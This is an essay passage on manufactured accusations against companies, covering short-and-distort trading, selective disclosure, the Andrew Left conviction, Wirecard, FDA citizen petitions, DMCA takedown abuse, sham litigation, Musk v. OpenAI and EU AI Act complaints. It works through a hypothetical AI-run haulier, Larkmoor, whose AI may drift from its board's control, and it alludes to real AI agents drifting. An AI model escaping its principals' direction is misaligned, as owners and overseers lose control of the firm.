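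Mitts cannot prove that the authors did the trading, and he accepts that aggregate data do not establish anyone's intent. An honest critic and a manipulator could leave the same record of trades. As Mitts notes in an online appendix, an author could argue in court that they sincerely thought the company was overvalued and bet against it, then bought after seeing other investors overreact.

Carson Block, who founded the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, has published a rebuttal rejecting the conclusion that short sellers like these are manipulating the market. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Block makes his living from short selling and Mitts discloses that he consults on short-and-distort disputes. It is still unknown who bought the puts, and settling that would take brokerage records that name the buyers. It is also unclear what a partial rebound means, since either manipulation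 or an ordinary overreaction to a true but minor criticism could cause one.

The result is also hard to apply to accusations like the one against Larkmoor, because the "Short Ideas" category mixes allegations of wrongdoing with ordinary arguments that a share is overpriced. Words related to fraud were no more common in the pseudonymous attacks than in the others. Mitts takes this as a sign that the profits come from trading on advance knowledge rather than from lurid content. The study is therefore decent evidence that somebody profits from brief falls in share price around pseudonymous criticism, but much weaker evidence about how often anyone invents a scandal.

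### Why a new name works

Mitts uses a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque to explain why investors may keep listening to people who mislead them. In the model, readers of a financial author do not know whether the author is honest or an opportunist, and they revise their opinion after each prediction succeeds or fails.

Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and the author's private information is right 80% of the time. Readers think there is a 50% chance that the author is honest. A dishonest author reports that information truthfully only half the time. A warning from this author then has a 65% chance of being right. After one wrong call, readers cut the chance that the author is honest from 50% to 29%, and after a second to 14%. The next warning has only a 54% chance of being right, so the price hardly moves. But if the author opens a new account, and readers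 treat it as they first treated the old one, the next warning again has a 65% chance of being right.

The data fit this fairly well. The rebounds and the unusual options trading were concentrated among authors who had no track record or a good one. Pseudonymous authors were especially likely to stop publishing once prices no longer responded to their articles. Some may have returned under other names, since after their first few articles, pseudonymous authors began to write more like authors who had left. Mitts warns, however, that the sample is too small for much confidence.

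Ignoring all pseudonymous authors could protect investors but would also deprive them of real information. On average, about two thirds of the price fall remained after five days, so some of what these authors published was presumably true. An honest analyst may also use a pseudonym because an employer forbids publishing, or for fear of a lawsuit that would be expensive even to win.

### Publishing one document and withholding another

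A trader can also mislead investors without saying anything false. Suppose the trader has two genuine documents about Larkmoor, the list showing the $4 million payments and the board minutes approving the account. Assume unexplained transfers like these turn up in 40% of drifted firms and 2% of innocent ones. Among firms with such a transfer, a diligent researcher would find minutes approving it at 80% of the innocent firms and 2% of the drifted ones.

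If the trader published both documents, investors would put the probability of drift at about 0.5% and the shares would stay at roughly $40. The trader publishes only the payments. What happens next depends on what investors make of the missing minutes:

| What investors assume about the author | Probability of drift | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| The author leaves out anything that helps the company | 17% | $36.20 |
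| The author publishes everything relevant | 50% | $28.20 |

In the second row, investors reason that an honest researcher would have looked for the minutes and published them, so there probably are none. That inference causes most of the damage. The trader can then close the short position, buy shares at the low price, and profit again if the price recovers when Larkmoor produces the minutes.

This version of the trade works best for someone with a good reputation, while a trader who lies outright needs an identity they can abandon. An accuser's record of accuracy therefore does not fully protect against it. Asking what else the accuser looked for and what they found is more useful. Once the minutes are included, the charge against Larkmoor fails the earlier test for telling selection from deception.

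An attack on Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, shows how little an author has to assert. In November 2016 a pseudonymous author called SkyTides published an article on Seeking Alpha alleging, among other things, an apparent payoff to a whistleblower. According to Mitts, the only support for this allegation was that a court had sealed parts of a former employee's complaint, from which SkyTides inferred a settlement. SkyTides wrote of "evidence", "allegations" and "claims", and those statements could all be literally true even if nothing improper had happened. The shares fell from $35.21 to $32.77 in three trading days, then climbed above their starting price on December 5. Somebody had bought a large number of puts the day before the article appeared. Nobody has shown that SkyTides bought them, or that the allegations were false.

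### Farmland Partners

The attack on Farmland Partners, a Colorado company that owns and rents out farmland, is better documented because its author eventually retracted it. In July 2018 he wrote on Seeking Alpha, under the pseudonym Rota Fortunae, that the company was lending money to tenants connected with it, that the loans inflated its revenue, and that it risked insolvency. He had bet against the shares, which fell 39% in a day.

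Farmland Partners sued, and the lawsuit revealed that Rota Fortunae was Quinton Mathews, a Texas researcher who had done paid work for a hedge fund. When they settled in June 2021, Mathews publicly admitted that the article contained inaccuracies and false allegations and agreed to pay the company more than he had made on the trade.

Mitts followed prices for only five trading days after each attack, but Farmland Partners' shares stayed below their old price for more than two years. A smaller company that depends on lenders may be more vulnerable to lasting harm than the companies Mitts studied, which were all worth at least $2 billion. Recovery also has to wait until someone answers the accusation convincingly, and in Farmland Partners' case the accuser himself gave the fullest answer three years later.

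By Mathews's own account the accusation meets the falsity test, and he plainly stood to gain. The knowledge test is harder to apply. He admitted that the claims were wrong, but that doesn't show he knew it when he published them, and a settlement is not a court finding. He might have been reckless, or he might have misread the company's accounts and found out later. So even with a retraction, a named author and three years of litigation, an outsider cannot be certain that this accusation was manufactured.

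### The conviction of Andrew Left

Prosecutors in Los Angeles found a way around that problem, though many honest critics of companies dislike it. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) credits Left, who publishes as Citron Research, with prescient calls on the Chinese property developer Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015. On June 1, 2026, a jury convicted him of running a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others. He made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by moving share prices with his commentary and trading the other way, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* (2026).

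The prosecutors' case against Andrew Left was about what he told the public about his own bets and beliefs. It did not rest on his reports being untrue, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026). Left emphasized this after the verdict, writing, "Not once did anyone say I lied," according to the Miami Herald.

On January 8, 2019, Left opened short positions in Roku, which makes streaming devices, and posted that the company was "uninvestible". After the shares fell, he posted that he was watching Roku from the sidelines, as though he had no money in it, and he made $700,000 from his short that day, according to the government's account in Bloomberg. Another time, he called a company a fraud on television and said he had closed only a small part of his position, when he had already closed most of it.

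Left used the same method to push prices up. In November 2018 he asked a portfolio manager whether he wanted to "make some fast money" and suggested building a case for the chipmaker Nvidia from other analysts' notes. Left bought call options that expired three days later and announced that Citron was buying, predicting that the shares, then at about $144, would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with the price around $150, he sold everything he had bought before the announcement for a profit of at least $960,000, according to the Justice Department.

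Much of the argument at trial concerned Left's disclaimer, which warned readers that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he knew he would and should have said so. The judge's instructions to the jury referred to half-truths, an idea taken from a Supreme Court case in which investors had sued Omnicare over its statements. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026) reports Block's objection that Omnicare was selling shares to the public and had filed a registration statement, while Citron had done neither and owed its social media followers no comparable duty.

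Block's objection is serious, but it addresses only whether Left had to disclose his plans. It does little to excuse his claim that he was watching from the side, which was misleading whatever duty he owed. Prosecutors also showed that he often set standing orders to sell at prices far from his published targets. This does not prove that he disbelieved the targets, since a trader can expect $165 eventually and still prefer a certain profit at $150. But he did this repeatedly over five years, which suggests that the targets had little to do with how he invested his own money.

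Critics of the verdict worry more about the speed of his exits. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict will scare short sellers "into silence", because they will fear prosecution for publishing negative research and getting out quickly. A short seller can have innocent reasons to get out quickly, since everybody has the same information after publication and the price could still rise for some unrelated reason. If prosecutors treat a fast exit as a sign of fraud, some true warnings will probably never appear, because short sellers pay for their research out of these trades.

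So far the visible effect has been on disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and after Left's indictment it added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital invited readers to assume that it had shorted large amounts just before publishing and would buy them back just afterwards. In late August, according to Institutional Investor, some investors who fund such firms were waiting to see whether the conviction would survive before deciding whether to continue.

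The judge set sentencing for August 31, 2026, with a maximum of 25 years on the scheme count, and Left intended to appeal afterward. His lawyer also asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form and found Left guilty on an 18th count, lying to a federal agent, that was never part of the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) explains. If the convictions stand, authorities will have a charge they can prove from trading records and messages without showing that the accusation itself was false.

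This helps a falsely accused company less than it might seem to. Suppose the trader who attacked Larkmoor had written at the top of the report, "I will close my entire position within the hour." That would answer the main complaint about Left's disclaimer, but Larkmoor would still face a misleading accusation. A trader who exposed real drift at Larkmoor but lied about the size of the bet could go to prison for the lie, even though the owners would have good reason to be grateful for the warning.

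### Wirecard, where the short sellers were right

The German authorities' handling of Wirecard shows the danger of judging an accusation by the trades around it. In 2016 short sellers published a report under the name Zatarra, accusing the company of money laundering and other misconduct. They were anonymous and profited when the shares fell, both features that Mitts found suspicious. Early in 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on suspected forgery and false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the shares dropped sharply.

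BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded in February 2019 by banning new short positions in Wirecard for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists over suspected market manipulation. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion listed in its accounts probably did not exist, and days later it filed for insolvency. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists that September.

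BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, because traders were betting against Wirecard around the time of the reports. But someone who knows that a damaging story is about to be published has as much reason to short the shares if the story is true as if it is false. Well-timed bets are good evidence that somebody expected the price to fall, and may be evidence of illegal trading, but they are probably little evidence either way about whether the story is true.

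Besides causing delay, the ban signaled to investors that BaFin thought the company was the victim, and it removed the people with the strongest financial reason to keep investigating. BaFin could have investigated the traders and separately demanded that someone confirm the bank balances. Confirmation would have protected an innocent company better than the ban did, because it would have refuted much of the accusation.

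### Companies that sell AI, and companies run by it

Short sellers already target companies over their claims about AI. In February 2025, two of them, Culper Research and Fuzzy Panda Research, published reports on AppLovin, an advertising-technology company that credits much of its growth to an AI system called AXON. Culper argued that the AI was a smokescreen for less respectable ways of getting apps onto phones. AppLovin's shares fell by about 12% on the day the reports came out, and its chief executive called the claims false and misleading. The shares later rose far above their earlier price, but that does not show who was right, since investors can be pleased with a company's profits for many reasons.

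AppLovin was growing fast and earning unusually high margins, and outsiders could not inspect the software it credited for both. Those are three of the warning indicators that Larkmoor shows. Culper accused AppLovin's managers of misdescribing their product, and managers can answer that charge by explaining how the product works. Farmland Partners' executives could likewise speak from their own knowledge about loans they had made. But if a short seller alleged that Larkmoor's AI was no longer under its board's control, the directors' assurances would count for much less, because the allegation is that the directors do not know what the system is doing.

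Another reason the share price might fall further for an AI-run firm is that investors know roughly how often ordinary companies falsify their accounts, but not how often AI-run firms drift from human direction. A reminder of OpenAI's agents could therefore greatly change their estimate of the risk. A trader who obtained the firm's logs could also publish one odd decision and withhold the record that explains it.

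Attacks may also become easier to produce. Activist investors increasingly used AI to pick their targets in the first half of 2026, according to a market-intelligence report described in Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season*. These investors mostly buy shares and press for changes, so this is only indirect evidence about short sellers. But software that can search filings for badly run companies can also find ones that merely look badly run. A language model can also write in a different style for each of a trader's pseudonyms, which would probably erase the stylistic traces that Mitts looked for.

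AI could also help the defence. Mitts confirmed with outside firms that trading programs already treated Seeking Alpha as an important news source during the years he studied. Programs that only react to a headline make the trader's job easier. A more capable system might detect that the report on Larkmoor never mentions the board, and hold off selling until somebody had asked about it. How much that would help depends on how fast Larkmoor could answer. Left often used options that expired on the day he published, so a company that needed until Thursday to find its minutes would be too late. If it could give investors a copy they trusted before lunch, the trader would be left holding options that were losing value by the hour.

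## Complaints and lawsuits brought by competitors

Larkmoor has no listed shares for Pellgate to bet against, but Pellgate can take its accusation to a regulator or a court. A strategic complaint is a complaint or lawsuit filed mainly to impose delay, cost or suspicion on the target. The person filing it may need only an official who is required to open a file, whereas a short seller needs investors to take the charge seriously, at least briefly.

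### How a losing complaint can pay

Suppose Larkmoor has applied for a permit to run trucks in a second region, and Pellgate earns an extra $200,000 for every month that Larkmoor stays out. Pellgate tells the licensing office that Larkmoor's AI is hiding money from its owners. The office has no chance of upholding the complaint, but there is a 60% chance that it withholds the permit during its five-month investigation. The complaint therefore earns Pellgate $600,000 on average, and its legal fees are $60,000. Withholding the permit counts as acting on the accusation, so its probability is included in p in the payoff condition given earlier. Leaving penalties aside, Pellgate would break even if the investigation took only about two weeks.

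The threat of a penalty may not do much to change this, because an office can reject a complaint without finding that anybody lied. It would tell both Pellgate and an honest complainant who had guessed wrong that the evidence fell short.

The target also has to pay for its defence. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets through engineers who had left xAI. *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of them, Xuechen Li, to steal secrets. xAI had already revised its complaint once, and the judge did not let it do so again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports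 that OpenAI then asked her to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees. That is a large bill for a case that was dismissed on the written complaint. OpenAI can afford it, but a haulier like Larkmoor might have to settle. None of this shows that xAI sued in bad faith, and Apple had brought a similar case against OpenAI days before the fee request.

A lawsuit can also expose secrets, because each side in a US case can usually demand the other's relevant documents before trial. Pellgate might obtain the pricing records that Larkmoor refused to show an inspector. A judge can restrict such records to lawyers and outside experts, which protects Larkmoor reasonably well if everyone obeys. Testimony is harder to keep private. At the trial of Musk's other lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's co-founder Greg Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides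 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Finally, the complaint lets Pellgate's sales staff truthfully tell customers that Larkmoor is under investigation over its AI, once the licensing office has opened a file. A supermarket would draw a different conclusion if the staff added that Pellgate had requested the investigation and that the office opens a file on every complaint.

### Petitions against generic drugs

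The best records of competitors' complaints come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone may send it a citizen petition asking it to act, or not to act, on a drug. Brand-name companies use these petitions to object to generics, the cheaper copies that other manufacturers sell once patents allow. A brand typically loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of a generic's arrival, according to Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* (2016). *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* points out that delaying a generic by even a few months can bring the brand hundreds of millions of dollars.

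Carrier and Minniti collected all 124 petitions aimed at pending generic applications between 2011 and 2015. Brand companies made up 92% of the petitioners. The FDA had issued 109 substantive decisions by the time of the study, and Carrier and Minniti count 100 of them (92%) as denials. Carrier's earlier study of a broader set of petitions, from 2001 to 2010, found that the FDA denied 81%.

The FDA's own figure is lower. Of the 265 petitions of this kind that it resolved from 2008 to September 2023, it denied 71%, granted 4% and gave mixed rulings on 22%, while petitioners withdrew the other 3%, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. Most of the gap comes from how mixed rulings are counted. Carrier and Minniti read 23 of them and judged 17 to be denials in substance. In one, on the eye drug Restasis, the FDA refused every request for extra tests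 of the generics and granted only a request to disclose its own testing methods. If the same share of mixed rulings in the FDA's longer series were denials in substance, the agency denied about 90% of the petitions it decided.

#### What a denial says about the petitioner

A 90% failure rate doesn't show how many petitioners were dishonest. Suppose the FDA denies 85% of sincere petitions and 99% of strategic ones. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 99/85, or about 1.16. If half of all petitions are strategic, the chance that a denied petition is strategic is only about 54%.

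Even sincere petitions may often fail. Petitioners often cannot see a generic maker's confidential application, so they may raise a concern that the FDA's scientists have already resolved. The agency may also agree that a danger exists but reject the proposed remedy. In 2011, two companies asked the FDA to limit certain impurities in the painkiller oxycodone. The agency had been trying to reduce those impurities since 2002, and it agreed to require limits or safety studies but refused to demand extra stability tests.

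The timing of a petition is more informative. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, a later article by Carrier, describes a petition that Mylan, the seller of the EpiPen allergy injector, filed in January 2015 against Teva's generic version. Teva had handed over detailed descriptions and drawings of its product in September 2010, in a lawsuit with Mylan's manufacturing partner. A company worried about patients would presumably have written sooner. Timing can also mislead. Carrier and Minniti found that 39% of the brand products involved drew a petition within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right, and that the FDA granted only 2% of those petitions. Generics are about to reach patients at that point, so an honest company also has reason to hurry.

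#### How much delay the petitions cause

In its report for fiscal 2023, the FDA attributes no delayed approvals to petitions that year. From 2008 to 2015 it counted only ten such delays. But the agency does not count a delay if it answers the petition within the legal deadline, now 150 days, even if the generic would have been ready for approval sooner without the petition. Carrier and Minniti found six generics that the FDA approved on the same day it resolved a petition against them, and 17 more approved in the same month.

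These coincidences may have arisen because reviewers held back the generics until they had dealt with the petitions, or because the FDA decided the petitions earlier and waited to announce both decisions together, perhaps to avoid a lawsuit in between. The total delay is therefore unknown. Single cases can be very expensive. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Wander, 2012) gives the example of the insomnia drug Ambien, where 1,225 days of delay cost $3.1 billion.

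Companies now file far fewer of these petitions. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal 2017 but received only four in fiscal 2023. The agency suggests that its 2019 guidance may have helped. Under that guidance, it examines a petition's purpose more closely. If it concludes that a company filed mainly to cause delay, it intends to say so publicly and refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. It reached no such conclusion about any petition in fiscal 2023. The threat of these measures may have deterred companies from filing, or brand companies may have found better ways to delay rivals.

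#### Forty-three filings over one drug

The FTC has already sued one company, ViroPharma, over its repeated filings with the FDA. ViroPharma, which Shire later owned, sold Vancocin capsules for a dangerous gut infection. Between 2006 and 2012 it made 43 filings with the FDA and sued the agency three times, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. Shire ViroPharma Inc., Defendant*. The FTC alleged that ViroPharma kept filing because it knew the FDA would not approve generics until it had answered the petitions.

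In April 2012 the FDA rejected the main petition as unsupported and approved three generics. FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020) recounts that Shire lost 70% of its Vancocin sales within a few months. The company had sold the drug by the time the FTC sued in February 2017. A federal district court dismissed the case because the FTC had sued under a law that applies only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. CA3blog's *New opinion — FTC’s suit against drug maker was filed too late* quotes a passage in which the appeals judges accepted that the filings had delayed generics for years and earned Shire hundreds of millions of dollars. The judges did not decide whether the filings broke competition law. The lower court had rejected Shire's defence that its petitions were protected speech to the government, according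 to Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings*, but that question never went to trial either.

Even 43 filings produced no finding that ViroPharma had abused the process. Proving abuse would probably be harder in a case about drift. The FDA can ask for data on whether a generic reaches the bloodstream as quickly as the original, and it has a deadline for answering. A licensing office would have no standard test of whether Larkmoor's systems still followed the board's orders, so Pellgate could keep proposing new things to check.

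### Takedown notices

Competitors can act faster under copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets a copyright owner notify a search engine or web host that a page infringes. A company that promptly removes the page keeps its legal protection, while one that refuses may face a lawsuit, so the page often comes down before any court has looked at the claim. The page's owner can object afterwards and can sue a sender who knowingly lied, though few had done so by 2005 (Goldman, 2005, *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*).

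Goldman was discussing the first large study of these notices, which Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published in full in 2006. They examined 876 notices from a public archive (Gasser 2005, *Sec. 512*). In 30% of them, the copyright claim raised a serious legal question, such as whether the material was fair use. Of the notices sent to Google to have search results removed, 57% came from businesses targeting "apparent competitors" (quoted in Copycense 2005).

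The 57% is the share of notices aimed at competitors. Many of those notices may have been justified, since a shop that copies another shop's photographs is probably a competitor, so the figure does not measure abuse, though people often cite it that way. Google supplied most of the archive, and the study could not track what companies did after receiving a notice. The study does show that competitors used the system heavily around 2005, and that many notices of all kinds rested on doubtful claims.

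Newer counts use better samples but do not include an updated figure for competitors. Urban later studied a random sample of 1,827 takedown requests from a six-month period with Brianna Schofield and Joe Karaganis, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. More than 28% were questionable. Nearly 5% pointed to pages that did not contain the work, and another 24% raised other problems, including fair use, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* (2016). Software was sending many of the notices by then, so careless automation probably accounts for a good part of the 28%. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, the larger project behind that sample, also included surveys and interviews of online services. Most described deliberate gaming of the process, "including to harass competitors", as quoted by WILMap, Stanford's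 guide to internet liability law. The smaller services had no usable samples of notices, so nobody could say how common this was.

In a 2017 article for the American Bar Association, Google said that it approved over 97% of complaints about search results, in under six hours on average, and that most came from a small group of trusted senders such as film and music associations. If so, competitors probably send a much smaller share of notices than they did in 2005. The article also describes odd cases, including a doctor who claimed copyright in his signature to suppress a document about the suspension of his medical licence.

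Restoring a page takes much longer than removing it. Southern (2026), in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google*, warns that live pages can vanish before anyone resolves the dispute. Pedro Dias, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable in July 2026, estimated that restoring each page takes two weeks or more, or a couple of months if an attacker sends several notices about it. He based this on experience with affected sites, not on a count. He also said that Google doesn't check who the sender is and that anyone can take down a competitor this way. Some of the best-known victims were reporters. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, twice lost articles from Google's results, the second time through a claim meant to hide its reporting on a company called Clickout Media.

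*Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* (Van der Sar) describes a Florida lawsuit in which one Miami publisher of dog-breed photo books accuses another of hiring a contractor to get the plaintiff's Meta accounts banned. The contractor allegedly filed takedown notices in the plaintiff's own name, then offered to withdraw them and name his client if the plaintiff took its pages down for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee. These are one side's claims. If they are true, the client was paying to have the pages offline, whether or not the copyright claims were valid.

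If a regulator suspended an AI-run firm's permit or bank access as soon as somebody alleged drift, accusers would gain the same advantage. Larkmoor's systems could draft a reply within minutes but would then have to wait for the regulator to read it.

### What US law counts as a sham

Punishing everyone who loses would deter honest complaints as well as strategic ones, so US antitrust law protects most requests to courts and agencies, even from companies that hope to ruin a rival. It makes an exception for shams, which the Supreme Court defined in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993).

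Professional Real Estate Investors ran a resort hotel in Palm Springs and rented films on videodisc for guests to watch in their rooms. Columbia and seven other studios sued the company for copyright infringement. It replied that the suit was a sham meant to keep it out of the market for in-room films. The studios lost the copyright claim because the judges decided that a hotel room was not a public place. The Supreme Court still held that the suit was not a sham. Courts elsewhere had sided with film owners over private screening rooms, so a reasonable studio could have expected to win.

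The Court's test has two parts. First, the lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed. Only then may a court consider motive and ask whether the litigant was trying to hurt a competitor through the process itself, such as its cost and delay, rather than through a favourable ruling. Because the studios' case had some merit, the hotel could not demand evidence on whether they cared about winning, or whether the damages could ever have repaid the cost of suing. The Court also warned judges against concluding that a case was unreasonable just because it failed.

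This rule protects a competitor that has a decent case but a bad motive, which is right if the purpose is to let true complaints through. It also protects a competitor that has a decent case but doesn't care about winning it. In a separate opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens objected that a suit could be likely to win something trivial and still be unreasonable to bring. For example, Pellgate might spend $400,000 suing Larkmoor over a genuine $200 debt so that Pellgate's lawyers could question Larkmoor's board for a week. Because Pellgate could realistically expect to win, the suit would not be a sham under the majority's wording.

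The test is weaker against accusations of drift. The Court said that a litigant may bring a novel claim without earlier rulings to support it if a reasonable person could see some chance of success. Nearly every claim that an AI-run firm is no longer under human control would be novel, because judges have not yet settled how much a board must understand about its systems or which records would prove that it is still in charge. A moderately skilled lawyer could therefore make most accusations against Larkmoor look arguable, and the court would never consider Pellgate's motives.

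The two parts also match poorly with the three tests for a manufactured accusation. Suppose Pellgate has a copy of the board minutes approving the second account and files suit without mentioning them. Pellgate knows the charge is false, but a reasonable litigant might expect to win on the facts Pellgate presents. The Court noted that misrepresentations made to a court don't have the protection that political lobbying does. That might help Larkmoor, but it would first have to show that Pellgate had the minutes.

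The test covers only antitrust liability. Judges have other ways to deal with abusive litigants, including fee awards like the one OpenAI wants from xAI, and agencies could impose penalties or require deposits. But to recover its losses under the test, a company must prove that a rival's complaint was a sham. Few complaints will meet that standard, and a strategic complainant with a good lawyer can plan to avoid meeting it.

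### Musk v. OpenAI

The lawsuit closest to an accusation of drift concerns an AI company run by people. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put in $38 million. In 2019 it set up a business arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion. Musk, who started xAI as a competitor in 2023, accused chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and enriching themselves. He asked for damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for Altman's removal from the board.

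If Musk was right, OpenAI departed from the legitimate directions of its founders and donors while humans were managing it. An accusation against an AI-run firm would have the same structure, but would be aimed at software instead of Altman and Brockman.

#### The verdict, the appeal and the counterclaim

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on May 18, 2026 and dismissed his claims. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) stresses that the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, so OpenAI's win is not evidence that the accusation was false.

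Musk said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal to be limited to a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable person in his position should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. So the appeal may well not resolve the question about the mission either.

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of a campaign of harassment that included a fake takeover bid of about $97 billion. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the counterclaim. The jury's verdict on the lateness of Musk's claims did not establish whether he had harassed OpenAI.

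#### What each side said about motive

OpenAI's lawyers made a standard argument against an accuser who stands to gain. They said that nobody had promised to keep the company a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control OpenAI and wanted to help xAI. Musk told jurors that the case was simple and that it's "not OK to steal a charity." He said he was responding to deceptive conduct that OpenAI's own board had noticed when it briefly fired Altman in 2023.

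Both accounts have support. Musk asked for the money to go to the charity, which counts against the idea that he wanted to profit directly. But Altman's removal would have disrupted xAI's most prominent competitor, and *AP* reports that Musk had once wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive. He could easily have believed the accusation and also welcomed the damage it would do.

Musk stood to gain, which meets one of the three tests, but whether his accusation was false and whether he knew it was false remain open. The sham test would probably not have helped OpenAI, since a claim that goes to a jury after three weeks of evidence is hard to call baseless. It also would not have made sense to ignore Musk because he was a competitor, since few ordinary donors could pay for such a case. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are more plausibly disinterested, and they negotiated with OpenAI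 for nearly a year before it completed its reorganization in October 2025. The reorganization left OpenAI's nonprofit foundation with 26% of the new company and some special governance rights. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. One reason is the time limit, which can defeat a private accuser even if the accusation is true.

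#### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also used the lawsuit to ask who was paying its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over information, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, a small AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about a California AI bill and denied that Musk funded the group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk raised reasonable questions about who was behind it.

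OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. If he had secretly paid several groups to make the same charge, they would count as one accuser. But a group's funding has little bearing on whether an argument is sound when readers can check it themselves, and messages about a state bill are only loosely related to a dispute over a nonprofit's founding. A small organization must also spend time and money responding to a subpoena, even if a judge later narrows it. An accused company can use legal process as strategically as an accuser can, and critics may withhold true warnings to avoid the legal burden.

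If Larkmoor's systems ran its legal department, they could send such demands to every critic at little cost. The critics would still need human lawyers, or AI they trusted, to answer them.

### Who can complain about an AI company

AI laws have begun to create official complaint channels, some of them open to competitors. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or company with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that polices AI products, even if they have suffered no harm. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Article sets no deadline like the FDA's 150 days, so neither the competitor nor the company it accuses can count on a decision by a particular date.

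Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems, the right to complain about the model's developer. A downstream provider may be a dissatisfied customer or a competitor, and is often both. Its complaint has to name the rule it thinks the developer broke, describe the facts and give reasons. This is a modest obstacle to vague accusations, since a company can't complain only that "the AI has slipped out of control" without identifying a duty it thinks the developer failed to meet.

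Complaints about these models have mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over their developers took effect. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A customer that depends on a model might start looking for another supplier as soon as it hears that the Commission is questioning the developer.

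Larkmoor does not develop models, so Pellgate would have to use Article 85. Larkmoor's AI hires its drivers, and the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI that calls for human oversight. Pellgate could turn its story about hidden money into a complaint that no human properly supervises the hiring. The authority might find and correct a real fault, which would help the drivers, but Pellgate could still tell customers that the investigation supports its original charge.

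California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Act also requires the office to provide a way for members of the public, including competitors' employees, to report such incidents. Its whistleblower protection is narrower, and stops a developer from punishing its own employees for certain disclosures only if their work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks.

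Whistleblower rules of this kind suit AI-run organizations badly because they are written for employees who see what is going wrong and fear for their jobs. In a firm where AI systems do most of the work, few employees may know enough to report anything. Overseers would then depend more on outsiders such as suppliers, customers and competitors, who have weaker protection and often more to gain from making an accusation.

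### Complaints in bulk

Each of these offices has to read what people send it, and AI has made complaints very easy to write. Something similar happened to curl, an open-source program that moves data across the internet. From 2019 its maintainers paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In earlier years they confirmed more than 15% of the reports as real, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Many of the reports were long, fluent and wrong, and showed signs that a language model had written them. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

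At 15%, the maintainers read about seven reports for each real flaw, and at 5% they read twenty. Most of the senders seem to have wanted the reward rather than to hurt curl, but a competitor could overwhelm an office deliberately. Suppose a regulator's staff can properly check 20 complaints a week and Pellgate's software produces 300 about Larkmoor, each citing different payments. The staff would need 15 weeks to clear them, and a supplier with a true warning about some other firm might wait most of that time.

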